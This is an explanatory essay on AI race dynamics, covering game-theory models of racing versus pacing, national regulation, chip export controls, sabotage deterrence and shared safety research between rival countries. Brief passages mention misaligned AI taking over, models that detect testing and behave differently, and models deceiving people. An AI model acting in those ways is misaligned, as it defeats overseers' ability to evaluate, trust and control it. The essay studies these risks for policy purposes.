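Whether rivals want to break such a bargain depends on how the prize compares with the danger. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, reduce this to one inequality. Two countries each choose careful or accelerated development. Being first to build AGI is worth A and being second is worth B. Both pay a cost c if either accelerates, which stands for the expected harm from accidents, misuse or war. A careful country facing an accelerating one comes first with probability x, which is below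 one half. Accelerating against a careful rival pays if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

If A is 100, B is 40 and x is 20%, the left side is 18. The table shows what a country can expect to get when the shared cost is below 18 and when it is above 18.

| Shared cost | This country's choice | If the rival is careful | If the rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Careful | 70 | 42 |
| 10 | Accelerate | 78 | 60 |
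| 25 | Careful | 70 | 27 |
| 25 | Accelerate | 63 | 45 |

With a cost of 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, but both then end up with 60 instead of the 70 they would get if both were careful. With a cost of 25, they face a coordination game. A country that expects its rival to be careful does best by being careful too. But one that expects its rival to accelerate will still accelerate, because the rival would expose it to the shared danger anyway and holding back would only reduce its chance of coming first.

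Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is of this second kind, which they call a trust dilemma. If superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, they reason, racing for it risks a war between great powers as well as loss of control, so countries that put survival first should prefer to cooperate. That is plausible if governments believe in both the advantage and the danger. A government that believes in the advantage but doubts the danger is back in the prisoner's dilemma. The outcome is worse in the one-round version of a newer RAND model, presented in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), where the United States and China sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring the most growth.

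Repeated play can help even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. In Abraham and colleagues' model, AGI fails to appear in each round with probability p. At p = 0.9, the countries can expect nine more rounds of ordinary benefits from AI, and at p = 0.5 only one. The threat works best when many rounds probably remain and careful development brings more benefit per round than mutual acceleration. Cooperation is therefore likely to get harder as both sides come to think AGI is close. Cooperation also fails if neither side can see what the other is doing.

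### A race that companies can slow at any time

Developers can revise their choices about safety by slowing down, watching their rivals and speeding up again, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models this kind of race between two companies.

Each company chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Its capability, A₁ or A₂, is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold X stands for how much capability safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a steady speed g, somewhere between 0 and 1. The gap

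D = (the higher of A₁ and A₂) − X

shows how far the leading company has outrun safety. When D is zero or less, there is no danger. Above zero, disaster can strike at any moment, at a rate, or hazard, that stays level or rises as the gap grows. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. A pause doesn't remove the danger at once, because systems that are already beyond the safety threshold remain dangerous until safety catches up.

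Until then, company 1 earns profit at the rate

e^(αA₁ − βA₂)

Each company's capability raises its own profits with weight α and lowers its rival's profits with weight β. Since α is larger than β, both companies earn more if they advance together. Each company discounts future profits at rate r.

The model compares two strategies, racing and pacing. Under racing, both companies always go at full speed. Under pacing, a company that is behind goes at full speed while the leader slows down or stops until they are level, and then both advance exactly as fast as safety does. If they are level but somewhat beyond the safety threshold, they pause until safety catches up. If they are too far beyond it, waiting does them more harm than good and they keep racing, so a plan to pace can come too late.

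To find out which behaviour is stable, Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as an "effective hazard". This is the constant hazard that would make racing exactly as valuable as it is under the real, changing one. For two companies that start level with each other and with safety, the value of each course, as a multiple of the current rate of profit, is

pacing = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing = 1 / (r − (α − β) + effective hazard)

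Pacing is worth more than racing if the effective hazard is above (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth that the companies get from racing together. If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, the growth that one company gives up by slowing down alone, slowing down is worthwhile even if the rival keeps racing.

| Effective hazard | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Racing and pacing |
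| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

The first row is the most worrying for everyone outside the companies. The danger there is too small to outweigh the companies' profits, but it may still be large. The companies count a disaster only as lost income and ignore the harm to the public. Two companies in this position have no deal to make, because both prefer to race, so somebody else would have to make racing less profitable. Fudenberg and Koh point out that companies that cared about wider losses would pace more readily.

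Fiercer rivalry widens the middle range because it gives companies more to gain from slowing down together, but no more reason to slow down alone. Suppose α is 2 and g is 0.5. With β at 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. With β at 1.8, each company's progress nearly cancels out the other's, and the lower cutoff drops to 0.1 while the upper stays at 1.0.

### The same slowdown with two different rivals

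Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. They set the effective hazard at 0.9, where both racing and pacing are stable. One company is exactly at the safety threshold with a capability of 0.2, and its rival is at 0.1. If the leader slows to the speed of safety, the rival closes the gap at a speed of 0.5 and catches up after 0.2 units of time. The value of slowing down depends on what the rival does next.

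| What the leader does | What the rival does once level | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Races from the start | Never catches up | 0.3448 |
| Slows until they are level, then races | Keeps racing | 0.3396 |
| Slows until they are level, then paces | Paces too | 0.370 |

A leader that slows down ends up about 7% better off if its rival slows down in response, and about 1.5% worse off if the rival never does. Self-interest can therefore support either outcome, depending on what the leader expects its rival to do. On these figures, slowing down is worthwhile if the leader sees more than a 17% chance that the rival will respond, provided the leader would notice straight away if it didn't.

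If the leader were ahead by 0.3 instead of 0.1, racing would become the better choice. Waiting would take three times as long and would be worth 0.3444 even with a cooperative rival, slightly less than racing for ever. A large lead can therefore be too valuable to give up, even though the idea of a safety tax might suggest that the leader would use it for safety.

These figures are not forecasts, and the unit of time is arbitrary. If one unit is a year, racing from the safety threshold brings an 80% chance of disaster within the first year, and r = 3 means the companies discount the future at 300% a year. If one unit is ten years, the 80% chance covers the first decade, and the discount rate is 30% a year. The effective hazard also falls tenfold, to 9% a year, and the cutoffs fall to 5% and 10%, so the two companies face the same choice. Only the relative sizes of the numbers matter, and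 nobody has measured them for real AI companies.

Companies can also back up pacing with a threat that if either speeds up, both will race for ever. Fudenberg and Koh show that this works if pacing is worth at least as much as racing and the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. Above that level, the threat is not credible, because a company would rather slow down than carry it out.

### Why faster safety progress doesn't end the race

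If safety research speeds up, g rises and both cutoffs fall, so pacing becomes stable in more situations and racing in fewer. The companies can advance quickly without entering dangerous territory, and racing gains them less. But racing also becomes less dangerous, because the companies take longer to outrun a threshold that is moving almost as fast as they are, so the effective hazard falls along with the cutoffs.

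The table compares two cases in which the hazard is a fixed multiple of the gap. The multiple of 6.41 comes from Fudenberg and Koh's worked example, and the other rows apply their formula to different values.

| Hazard per unit of gap | Speed of safety, g | Cutoffs | Effective hazard | What is stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.41 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.0 | 0.90 | Racing and pacing |
| 6.41 | 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.26 | Only pacing |
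| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.0 | 0.51 | Racing and pacing |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.01 and 0.02 | 0.015 | Racing and pacing |

Faster safety work eliminates the racing outcome when the danger rises steeply, but when it rises more gently, racing remains stable even if safety advances 99% as fast as capability. Funding more safety research makes it easier for rivals to cooperate, but they may still need a way to reach the better outcome together.

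This seems to conflict with Stafford and colleagues' finding that a safer technology can tempt countries into using it. But they consider a fix that makes a reckless choice more attractive by making it less likely to end in disaster. A higher g instead raises the level of capability that carries no danger, so companies gain more from staying within it.

### Progress that rivals can't see

A company may use a model internally for months before its rivals learn what it can do. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model as a fixed lag L between developing a capability and deploying it where others can see it. A company that secretly races during the lag builds up a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival can react. Even if the rival then races for ever, the cheater keeps that lead until a disaster occurs.

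How much a lag harms pacing depends on the hazard. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails with any lag. If the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any lag, because racing is too dangerous even for a company that nobody is watching. In between, if the hazard also never exceeds the upper cutoff, pacing survives only up to a maximum lag.

Suppose the values from the worked example stay the same, except that the hazard jumps to 0.9 as soon as capability passes the safety threshold and stays there. Pacing is then worth 0.4. Secret racing is worth 0.382 with a lag of 0.3 and 0.410 with a lag of 1, so it beats pacing only at the longer lag. The two are equal at a lag of about 0.61. If the hazard is only 0.6, the longest lag at which secret racing is no better than pacing falls to about 0.09. Companies that believe the danger is modest therefore need to see each other's progress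 much sooner.

In this version of the model, a system earns profits and creates danger only after deployment. But internal systems have caused harm too, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Counting the danger before deployment would make secret racing somewhat less tempting, since the cheater would face the risk earlier, but its rivals would also face that risk without knowing it.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example to an outside evaluator such as METR.

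*Racing to Ruin*, which they published two months earlier, adds the problem of trust. In its model, a company that stops developing can't start again, and its rival finds out only after a random delay. If the news arrives too slowly, neither company gains by stopping, and both may race until disaster is certain. If it arrives fast enough, both companies eventually stop in every stable outcome. But each would rather wait to stop until it has confirmed that the other has. Under some further conditions, this waiting pushes capability past the point where they would stop with perfect information. The excess shrinks at least in proportion to the average delay.

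Each company may also suspect that its rival is the type that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh find that when trust is low, every stable outcome is a race to disaster. When trust is moderate, stopping immediately and racing to the end are both stable. When trust is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race for ever.

Greater transparency can do harm before it does good. When rivals have intermediate trust in each other and detection becomes somewhat faster, a company loses little by continuing until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. If both wait for confirmation, stopping early together is no longer a possible outcome. It becomes possible again once detection is fast enough. A disclosure scheme that speeds up detection only somewhat could therefore be worse than none, though this result comes from a model in which stopping is permanent. The training halts of 2026 lasted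 from days to weeks, and a company that can resume has less reason to wait for its rival to stop first.

### When information helps and when it harms

Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing more about rivals raises the danger, while Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes cooperation harder. Both can be right because they describe different points in a race.

In Armstrong's model, each team chooses its safety level once, and then one team wins. A team that learns its rival is close can respond only by choosing a lower safety level. It can't offer to slow down if the other does, or speed up later if the other cheats. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, nobody wins outright and the companies keep adjusting. A company that can see its rival's progress can reward restraint and punish cheating, which makes restraint worthwhile.

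So the value of information depends on how much time is left to act on it. If companies have years of competition ahead of them and a small lead isn't decisive, each should want to see what the other is doing. In the last stage of a race to build a system that would give its owner lasting power, news that the rival is a week behind could be disastrous. Emery-Xu and colleagues' parameter m measures how decisive a small lead is, and public information becomes the more dangerous kind only when small leads are decisive.

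Sharing information about restraint while keeping information about capability private would help, but the two are hard to separate. An inspector who confirms that a company has stopped its largest training run also reveals something about how far the company had got. Greater secrecy has its own problem, since Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that it can get in the way of the trust an agreement needs. The best time to set up monitoring is probably early, while the leaders still expect a long contest and before either knows it is about to win.

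### Where the assumptions strain

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models have two companies, but there are more at the frontier. In Armstrong's model, with full information, an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42% to 67%. *Racing to Ruin* shows that the limit on how far companies race still holds with more than two, but only if each sees immediately when another stops. In practice, every extra company is one more that might not respond. If each of four rivals has an independent 80% chance of matching a slowdown, the chance that all four match it is only 41%.

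The September model also fixes the speed of safety progress, whatever the companies do, but they do much of the safety research themselves. If a company that slows down moves its staff to safety work, as Anthropic did in November, g rises and pacing becomes more attractive. But slowing down lowers g if safety research depends on stronger systems to study.

In the worked example, with safety advancing at 0.5, pacing together is worth 0.4 and racing together 0.345. If pacing raised the speed of safety to 0.7, it would be worth 0.435. Pacing would lose its advantage only if it cut the speed of safety by four fifths, to 0.1. So in this example, the companies would still do better to pace together even if safety research were much slower without frontier systems. At lower hazards, a smaller cut would erase the advantage.

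The least realistic assumption seems to be that both companies agree on the danger. Suppose one believes the effective hazard is 0.9 and the other believes it is 0.3. Because 0.3 is below the lower cutoff of 0.5, the second company expects to gain by racing no matter what the first does. Neither better monitoring nor a promise to reciprocate will change its mind, so to its rival it will look just like the type that never stops.

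Abraham and colleagues also assume a shared view, and they list differing perceptions as a limitation of their work. They expect incentives to keep favouring acceleration until rivals have a common understanding of the global risks. If so, joint research on how dangerous the systems are could do more for cooperation than an early treaty on pace, but only if it produced evidence that the more optimistic side accepts. The research could also show that the danger is lower than the cautious side thought, which would give the companies less reason to slow down.

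## What a country can do on its own timetable

When rivals disagree about how dangerous AI is, a government can still act at home. It can pass a law without asking other countries and enforce it through its own courts and inspectors. If several governments try different rules, others can copy the ones that work. A country whose developers are ahead can also slow them down for a while without falling behind.

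Some people go further and argue that the safest course is for one country or alliance to stay ahead of everyone else in AI. That claim needs its own evidence, because a government can regulate AI well without being ahead, and the country that is ahead may not regulate it at all.

### Rules already in force

By December 2026, the main rules ran on quite different schedules.

| Rules | Dates | What they ask of developers | How binding |
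|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties on general-purpose models since August 2025; duties on high-risk uses postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Makers of the most capable models must assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents | Fines, and power to order a model off the EU market |
| California | Since January 2026 | Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | Fines |
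| New York | From January 2027 | Similar duties, with faster incident reports | Fines |
| White House Accord | Signed on 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, an internal oversight team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Voluntary |
| China | Generative AI rules since August 2023; rules on humanlike AI services since July 2026 | Security assessments for many public services; limits on AI that imitates a person | Regulators can suspend a service |

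Such rules change what companies do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is one result. ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable customised humanlike agents as China's July rules approached, according to the South China Morning Post.

None of these rules sets a pace for capability work, though. A company can publish its safety framework, report every incident on time and still race to build more capable models. The EU's power to order a model off its market is the strongest in the table. But it works better against a dangerous product than against a model that does damage in another country before release, as OpenAI's models did in July.

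A government can also postpone its own deadlines as easily as it sets them. The EU delayed some duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, by 16 months and others by 12, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a legal article of July 2026. The deadlines for makers of the most capable models did not change, so the delay affects job applicants more than it affects frontier development.

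### Fifty timetables inside one country

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and the federal government and the states have argued for well over a year about who should write the rules. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court.

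Federal pressure has affected state AI legislation even without a federal statute behind it. A Utah bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a state House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it.

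The balance may now shift, since Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and the FRONTIER Act, a bill covering the largest developers, is being rewritten by one of its authors. The original would have barred states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, but the new outline would override only weaker state laws. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), it would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

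In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, calls the states "laboratories of democracy" because Congress can watch several approaches and build on the best. Keith also reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, replied by pointing to state laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do it. Schruers thinks such conflicts hurt small companies most.

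Experiments of this kind can show whether companies file honest reports or whether auditors find real faults, but they can't show much about catastrophes. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is 2% in a state with a lax rule and 1% in a state with a strict one. After ten years, there is an 18% chance that the lax state has had a disaster and a 10% chance that the strict state has. Most likely neither has, and nobody has learned which rule was better. Fiefia himself would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. By the same reasoning, one country's law isn't enough for risks that cross national borders.

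The White House chose a lighter approach in September, a voluntary agreement between Trump and six AI companies (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The outside auditor and the independent board committee may be its most useful parts, since many developers already had internal safety teams. But the Accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so two companies could pass audits of very different strictness.

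The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that the regular meetings the companies promised to hold to set standards may break competition law, and that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A government that wants its own companies to slow down together may therefore have to give them legal permission, which it could do without any other country's help.

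### Staying ahead as a safety policy

The best-known case for a national lead comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and a co-author of the work on growth and existential risk. In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage and warned that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He also argued that a country with a large enough lead can use some months of it to get alignment right at the most dangerous moment. He wanted much tighter security at AI companies so that rivals couldn't steal the lead.

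Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind this kind of view:

- AGI is feasible soon.
- Whoever controls it while competitors don't gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else.
- A nation's security depends on who gets that advantage.
- Some other country is racing or is likely to.

The second assumption is particularly important because, if AI never gives anyone such an advantage, a country that falls behind can catch up later.

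The US government has adopted much of this view. In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race", and Trump wrote in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Later that month, he ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The text of the order, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, applies the new term to systems the law already calls AI, so the change doesn't mean the government thinks machines far beyond human ability have arrived. In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and keep America in the lead. The force's report on risks and opportunities is due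 around the start of February 2027.

These statements explain why the country should be ahead, but they don't commit it to giving up any of its lead for safety. Without that commitment, Aschenbrenner's safety argument is far weaker.

### How much time a lead buys

Estimates of America's AI lead over China measure different things. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. It compared when released models reached the same score on a combined index of benchmarks. The comparison excludes unreleased models, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

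*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its sample of AI supercomputers and China had 15%. These hardware shares are a better guide to who can train large models next year than to who has the better model now. Amodei's remark that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart is about a third kind of lead, between companies in the same country.

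A company can use only its lead over its nearest competitor, probably another American company, to make time for safety work. Only a government that slows all its developers at once can use the country's lead over other countries. This is a good argument for national law over voluntary restraint.

Suppose the leading country is L months ahead and slows to a fraction s of its normal speed, while the follower continues at full speed. The lead then lasts

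L / (1 − s) months

A leading country that slows down can't gain more extra time than the lead it started with. With a four-month lead, it can halt completely for four months before the follower draws level. At half speed, the lead lasts eight months, but the leader makes four months of normal progress in that time, so it gains only four extra months. At three-quarters speed, the lead lasts 16 months and the leader makes 12 months of normal progress, so it again gains four.

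The choice between halting and slowing down does affect when the time becomes available. A halt puts all four months just before one dangerous step, while a slowdown spreads them out and gives safety researchers newer systems to study.

### When the follower learns from the leader

That calculation assumes the follower's speed doesn't depend on the leader. In practice, a follower can read the leader's research, train its own models on answers from the leader's models (distillation), or steal the model files, and it has more to copy the further behind it is.

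As an illustration, suppose the follower would manage 60% of the leader's normal speed by itself, and copying adds 10 percentage points for every month it is behind:

follower's speed = 0.6 + 0.1 × gap in months

At a gap of four months, the follower moves exactly as fast as the leader, so the lead stays at four months. If the leader then slows to a speed s below 0.6, the lead lasts

10 × ln[1 + 0.4 / (0.6 − s)] months

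| Leader's speed | Lead lasts, independent follower | Extra time | Lead lasts, copying follower | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 4 months | 4 months | 5.1 months | 5.1 months |
| Half speed | 8 months | 4 months | 16.1 months | 8 months |
| 60% | 10 months | 4 months | Never quite runs out | 4.8 months in the first year |

A leading country gains more time by slowing down if its follower copies its work than if the follower advances independently, because a follower that copies slows down too. In that case, a moderate slowdown is better than a halt, which lets the follower copy everything available and then overtake the leader through its own work.

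Speeding up also extends a lead less than better security does. If the leader goes 20% faster, its lead gradually grows from four months to six, but the follower ends up going 20% faster too, so both countries reach dangerous capabilities sooner. If better security halves what the follower can copy, the lead grows to eight months while the leader stays at its normal speed. But if a spy steals the newest model's files, the lead could disappear in a day.

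Nobody has measured how much Chinese developers depend on American models, and the real figures may be very different. A follower might also respond to a slowdown by investing more, which would raise the speed it can reach alone. Still, someone who believes China mostly copies has less reason to fear slowing down than someone who believes it would keep up on its own.

### Chip restrictions

A country can also lengthen its lead by slowing its rival. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China for several years, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule to close this loophole. The Associated Press called it the latest step to limit China's use of US chips for training its best models (*Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access*,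 2026).

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains the rule, which covers data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give companies headquartered in China, or another country under a US arms embargo, access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting the work between buildings.

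Data centres that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the buyer belongs to an American company that meets reporting requirements. Suppliers must keep records of who owns a data centre's customers, because a Chinese company could otherwise rent through a subsidiary.

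In the example above, a restriction that cut the follower's own speed from 60% to 50% would eventually lengthen the lead from four months to five, though after a year it would be only about 4.7 months. The leader would gain this time without going any faster, which makes chip restrictions attractive to someone who wants to slow down safely. The longer lead adds nothing to safety if American companies keep going at full speed.

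American policy has also been inconsistent. Lau and colleagues report, based on licensing records, that by May 2026 the same department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, more than a thousand times the new rule's threshold. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments to China. Some members of Congress want to ban sales of the most advanced chips permanently. Such a ban would be harder to reverse for commercial reasons, but also harder to lift as a concession in negotiations.

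### What a race does to the winner

The main objection to pursuing a lead is that it increases the dangers it should protect against. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five kinds of catastrophe that AI could cause:

- Misaligned systems take over.
- Whoever controls AGI uses it to dominate others.
- A country attacks its rival to stop it getting AGI first.
- Repeated disruptions wear society down until it collapses.
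- People hand over power to AI bit by bit, even though each system does what its users want.

The two authors argue that these five possibilities rest on different assumptions, so ruling out one doesn't rule out the rest. If each had an independent 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. A few months' lead might help with the first, but several of the others could happen long after somebody wins the race.

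People who want one country to lead can reply that a careful leader is still better than a careless one and can slow down near the end. This is reasonable if the leader knows when the end is near and is willing to stop when its advantage is greatest. Companies under much less pressure found that hard in 2026.

The other objections concern how rivals respond. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn of a security dilemma, in which the steps one country takes to protect itself make another feel threatened, so both end up less safe. They see three dangers for a country that races: it may lose the race, it may trigger a war, or humanity may lose control of the AI.

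War could start in several ways. AI capability is harder to measure than a stock of planes and missiles, so two governments can each believe they are stronger. A cyberattack might have disabled one side's weapons before a crisis without that side's leaders knowing. A government might also fear that its rival's AI will soon find its submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would leave it unable to retaliate against a nuclear attack. That fear would give it a reason to strike early.

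In a reply reported by Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon says he thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. If he is right, a lead in AI is less threatening to rivals. It is also less valuable to the country that has it, because a nuclear power that can still retaliate is hard to dominate. But even unjustified fears can make a government quick to attack in a crisis.

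Much depends on whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues think that it doesn't yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, and that an American sprint could change this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they think no such certainty exists and that a country's behaviour affects its opponent's. However, intentions can change in secret, and a country that waits for proof may be too late to catch up. That risk justifies good intelligence, strong security and perhaps a modest lead, but it is a weaker argument for going as fast as possible, especially if much of the extra progress leaks to the country behind.

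### Threatening to sabotage a rival

A country that fears falling behind could also threaten to stop the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a policy based on this threat, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate AI, its rivals sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks on training runs and going as far as physical attacks on data centres if those fail. The threat of sabotage should deter every state from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers are already more or less in this position, and they want to make it stable by clarifying how each side would escalate and by building data centres away from cities.

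This is almost the opposite of Aschenbrenner's plan, because a large lead now invites an attack. Sabotage could also reverse a small lead. If a country is four months ahead and an attack sets it back by six, its rival is then two months ahead and becomes the next target.

Deterrence works only if a government can see what its rival is doing, recognise the dangerous step in time and do enough damage to stop it. If it has a 70% chance of noticing in time and a 70% chance that the sabotage works, it will stop its rival 49% of the time. That might deter a cautious government, but probably not one that expects to win everything. Data centres are easy to find, but a sudden advance might come from better software running on chips that were already there.

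Supporters can reply that a threat can deter even if it isn't certain, and that spies are likely to learn about a project involving thousands of people. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that carefully designed deterrence might discourage racing, though they also count preventive war among the dangers of a race. The threat is most dangerous when it is vague, because a government that doesn't know what its rival would treat as a bid for dominance could provoke an attack with an ordinary training run. Even a policy of threats therefore requires the two sides to tell each other where the limits are.

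## What countries can do in step

Rivals that explain their red lines to each other are already cooperating a little, and they have good reasons to do more. Harm from AI crosses borders, so a country with excellent rules can still suffer a cyberattack or an epidemic that somebody prepared with a foreign model.

The least careful developer also strongly affects everyone's risk. Suppose two careful countries each have a 1% chance per year of causing a global disaster, and a careless one has a 5% chance. If these chances are independent, the total risk is 6.9% a year. It falls to 5.9% if both careful countries halve their own risk, and to 4.4% if only the careless one does. In this example, the careful countries would gain more by helping the careless one reduce its risk than by reducing their own.

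Countries also sacrifice less by slowing down together, because they may keep their relative positions, whereas a country that slows down alone falls behind its rivals.

Countries can share safety research, agree on tests and thresholds, or limit the pace of development together. Each of these needs more trust than the one before, because a country gains more by cheating. A country that uses its rivals' safety research but keeps its own research secret still makes its models safer, which is good for everyone. One that fakes its test results can release a dangerous model while the others hold theirs back. One that secretly ignores a limit on pace might gain a lead that the others can't overcome.

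### Safety research that rivals can share

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. As Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues explain in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), both sides wanted to avoid accidents, and the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets.

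To find AI research that is similarly safe to share, they consider four risks. Joint work might advance the most capable AI everywhere, help a rival more than it helps you, reveal secrets, or give a rival an opening for sabotage. They apply these to four areas of research:

| Area | What could go wrong | What makes it safer to share |
|---|---|---|
| Verification (ways to check claims about AI systems) | Inspectors learn about a rival's hardware and security; someone hides a flaw in a jointly built tool | Checking only agreed facts; building the tools in the open and paying people to find flaws |
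| Protocols (written standards and good practice) | Governments push standards that favour their own companies | Sticking to methods that everybody already knows |
| Infrastructure (shared computers and software) | A rival uses it for capability work or tampers with it | Sharing general testing software instead of computing power |
| Evaluations (tests of capability and safety) | Tests for weapons skills reveal secrets; testing techniques improve a rival's models | Choosing less sensitive subjects, such as false or biased answers |

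Evaluations are harder to share than they look, because a technique that reveals a model's capabilities can also increase them. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" improves its answers on many tasks. Testers use this instruction to see the most a model can do, and some developers now build it into their products.

Bucknall and colleagues think countries can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't rule any of them out. They assess only the risks, not how much safety each area would add. Some topics may be easy to cooperate on partly because doing so changes little. For example, a common definition of an AI incident gives away no secrets, but it won't stop a model from deceiving anyone. Governments still need a shared definition before they can usefully warn each other about incidents.

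American and Chinese scientists already work together more than scientists from any other two countries. Bucknall and colleagues found that China has been the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Such collaboration can also spread capability. For example, a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in China introduced deep residual networks in 2015, a design that greatly advanced AI in general.

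*The Singapore Consensus* (2025) lists safety research that scientists from rival countries jointly support. It came out of an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They took part as individuals, so the list doesn't bind their employers or governments.

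Some of the topics are "areas of mutual interest", meaning work that developers would choose to share for their own benefit. The document compares these developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on aviation safety. Its first example is carefully defined risk thresholds, and it also lists some verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations. Its view is slightly more optimistic than that of Bucknall and colleagues, whose work it draws on, because it includes evaluations.

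The aircraft analogy works best for research that only makes AI safer. It is weaker for research like RLHF, which made models both safer and more useful and so gave companies a commercial reason not to share their best methods.

Researchers met in Singapore again on 18 and 19 May 2026, this time from 13 countries. Contributors included people from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Incidents had become common enough that the researchers made society's resilience to AI accidents and misuse a separate research priority. They also called for tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested.

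Resilience work may be some of the easiest for rival countries to share. A faster way to repair hospital software protects whoever uses it and reveals little about anyone's AI models.

### Shared tests and thresholds

In November 2023, governments including those of the United States and China signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. They agreed that many of AI's risks are international and that countries can best deal with them together, but the declaration set no tests or limits.

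The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced more specific promises. A few leading developers had already published safety frameworks, and 13 more agreed to do so before a summit in Paris the following February. According to Bucknall and colleagues, these commitments cover how to identify and manage risks, what level of risk is unacceptable, and what to do when a model exceeds that level. A think tank under China's industry ministry later released its own safety commitments, which 17 companies signed in the first round. Companies in both countries had then made public promises about safety, but there was no common test of whether they were keeping them.

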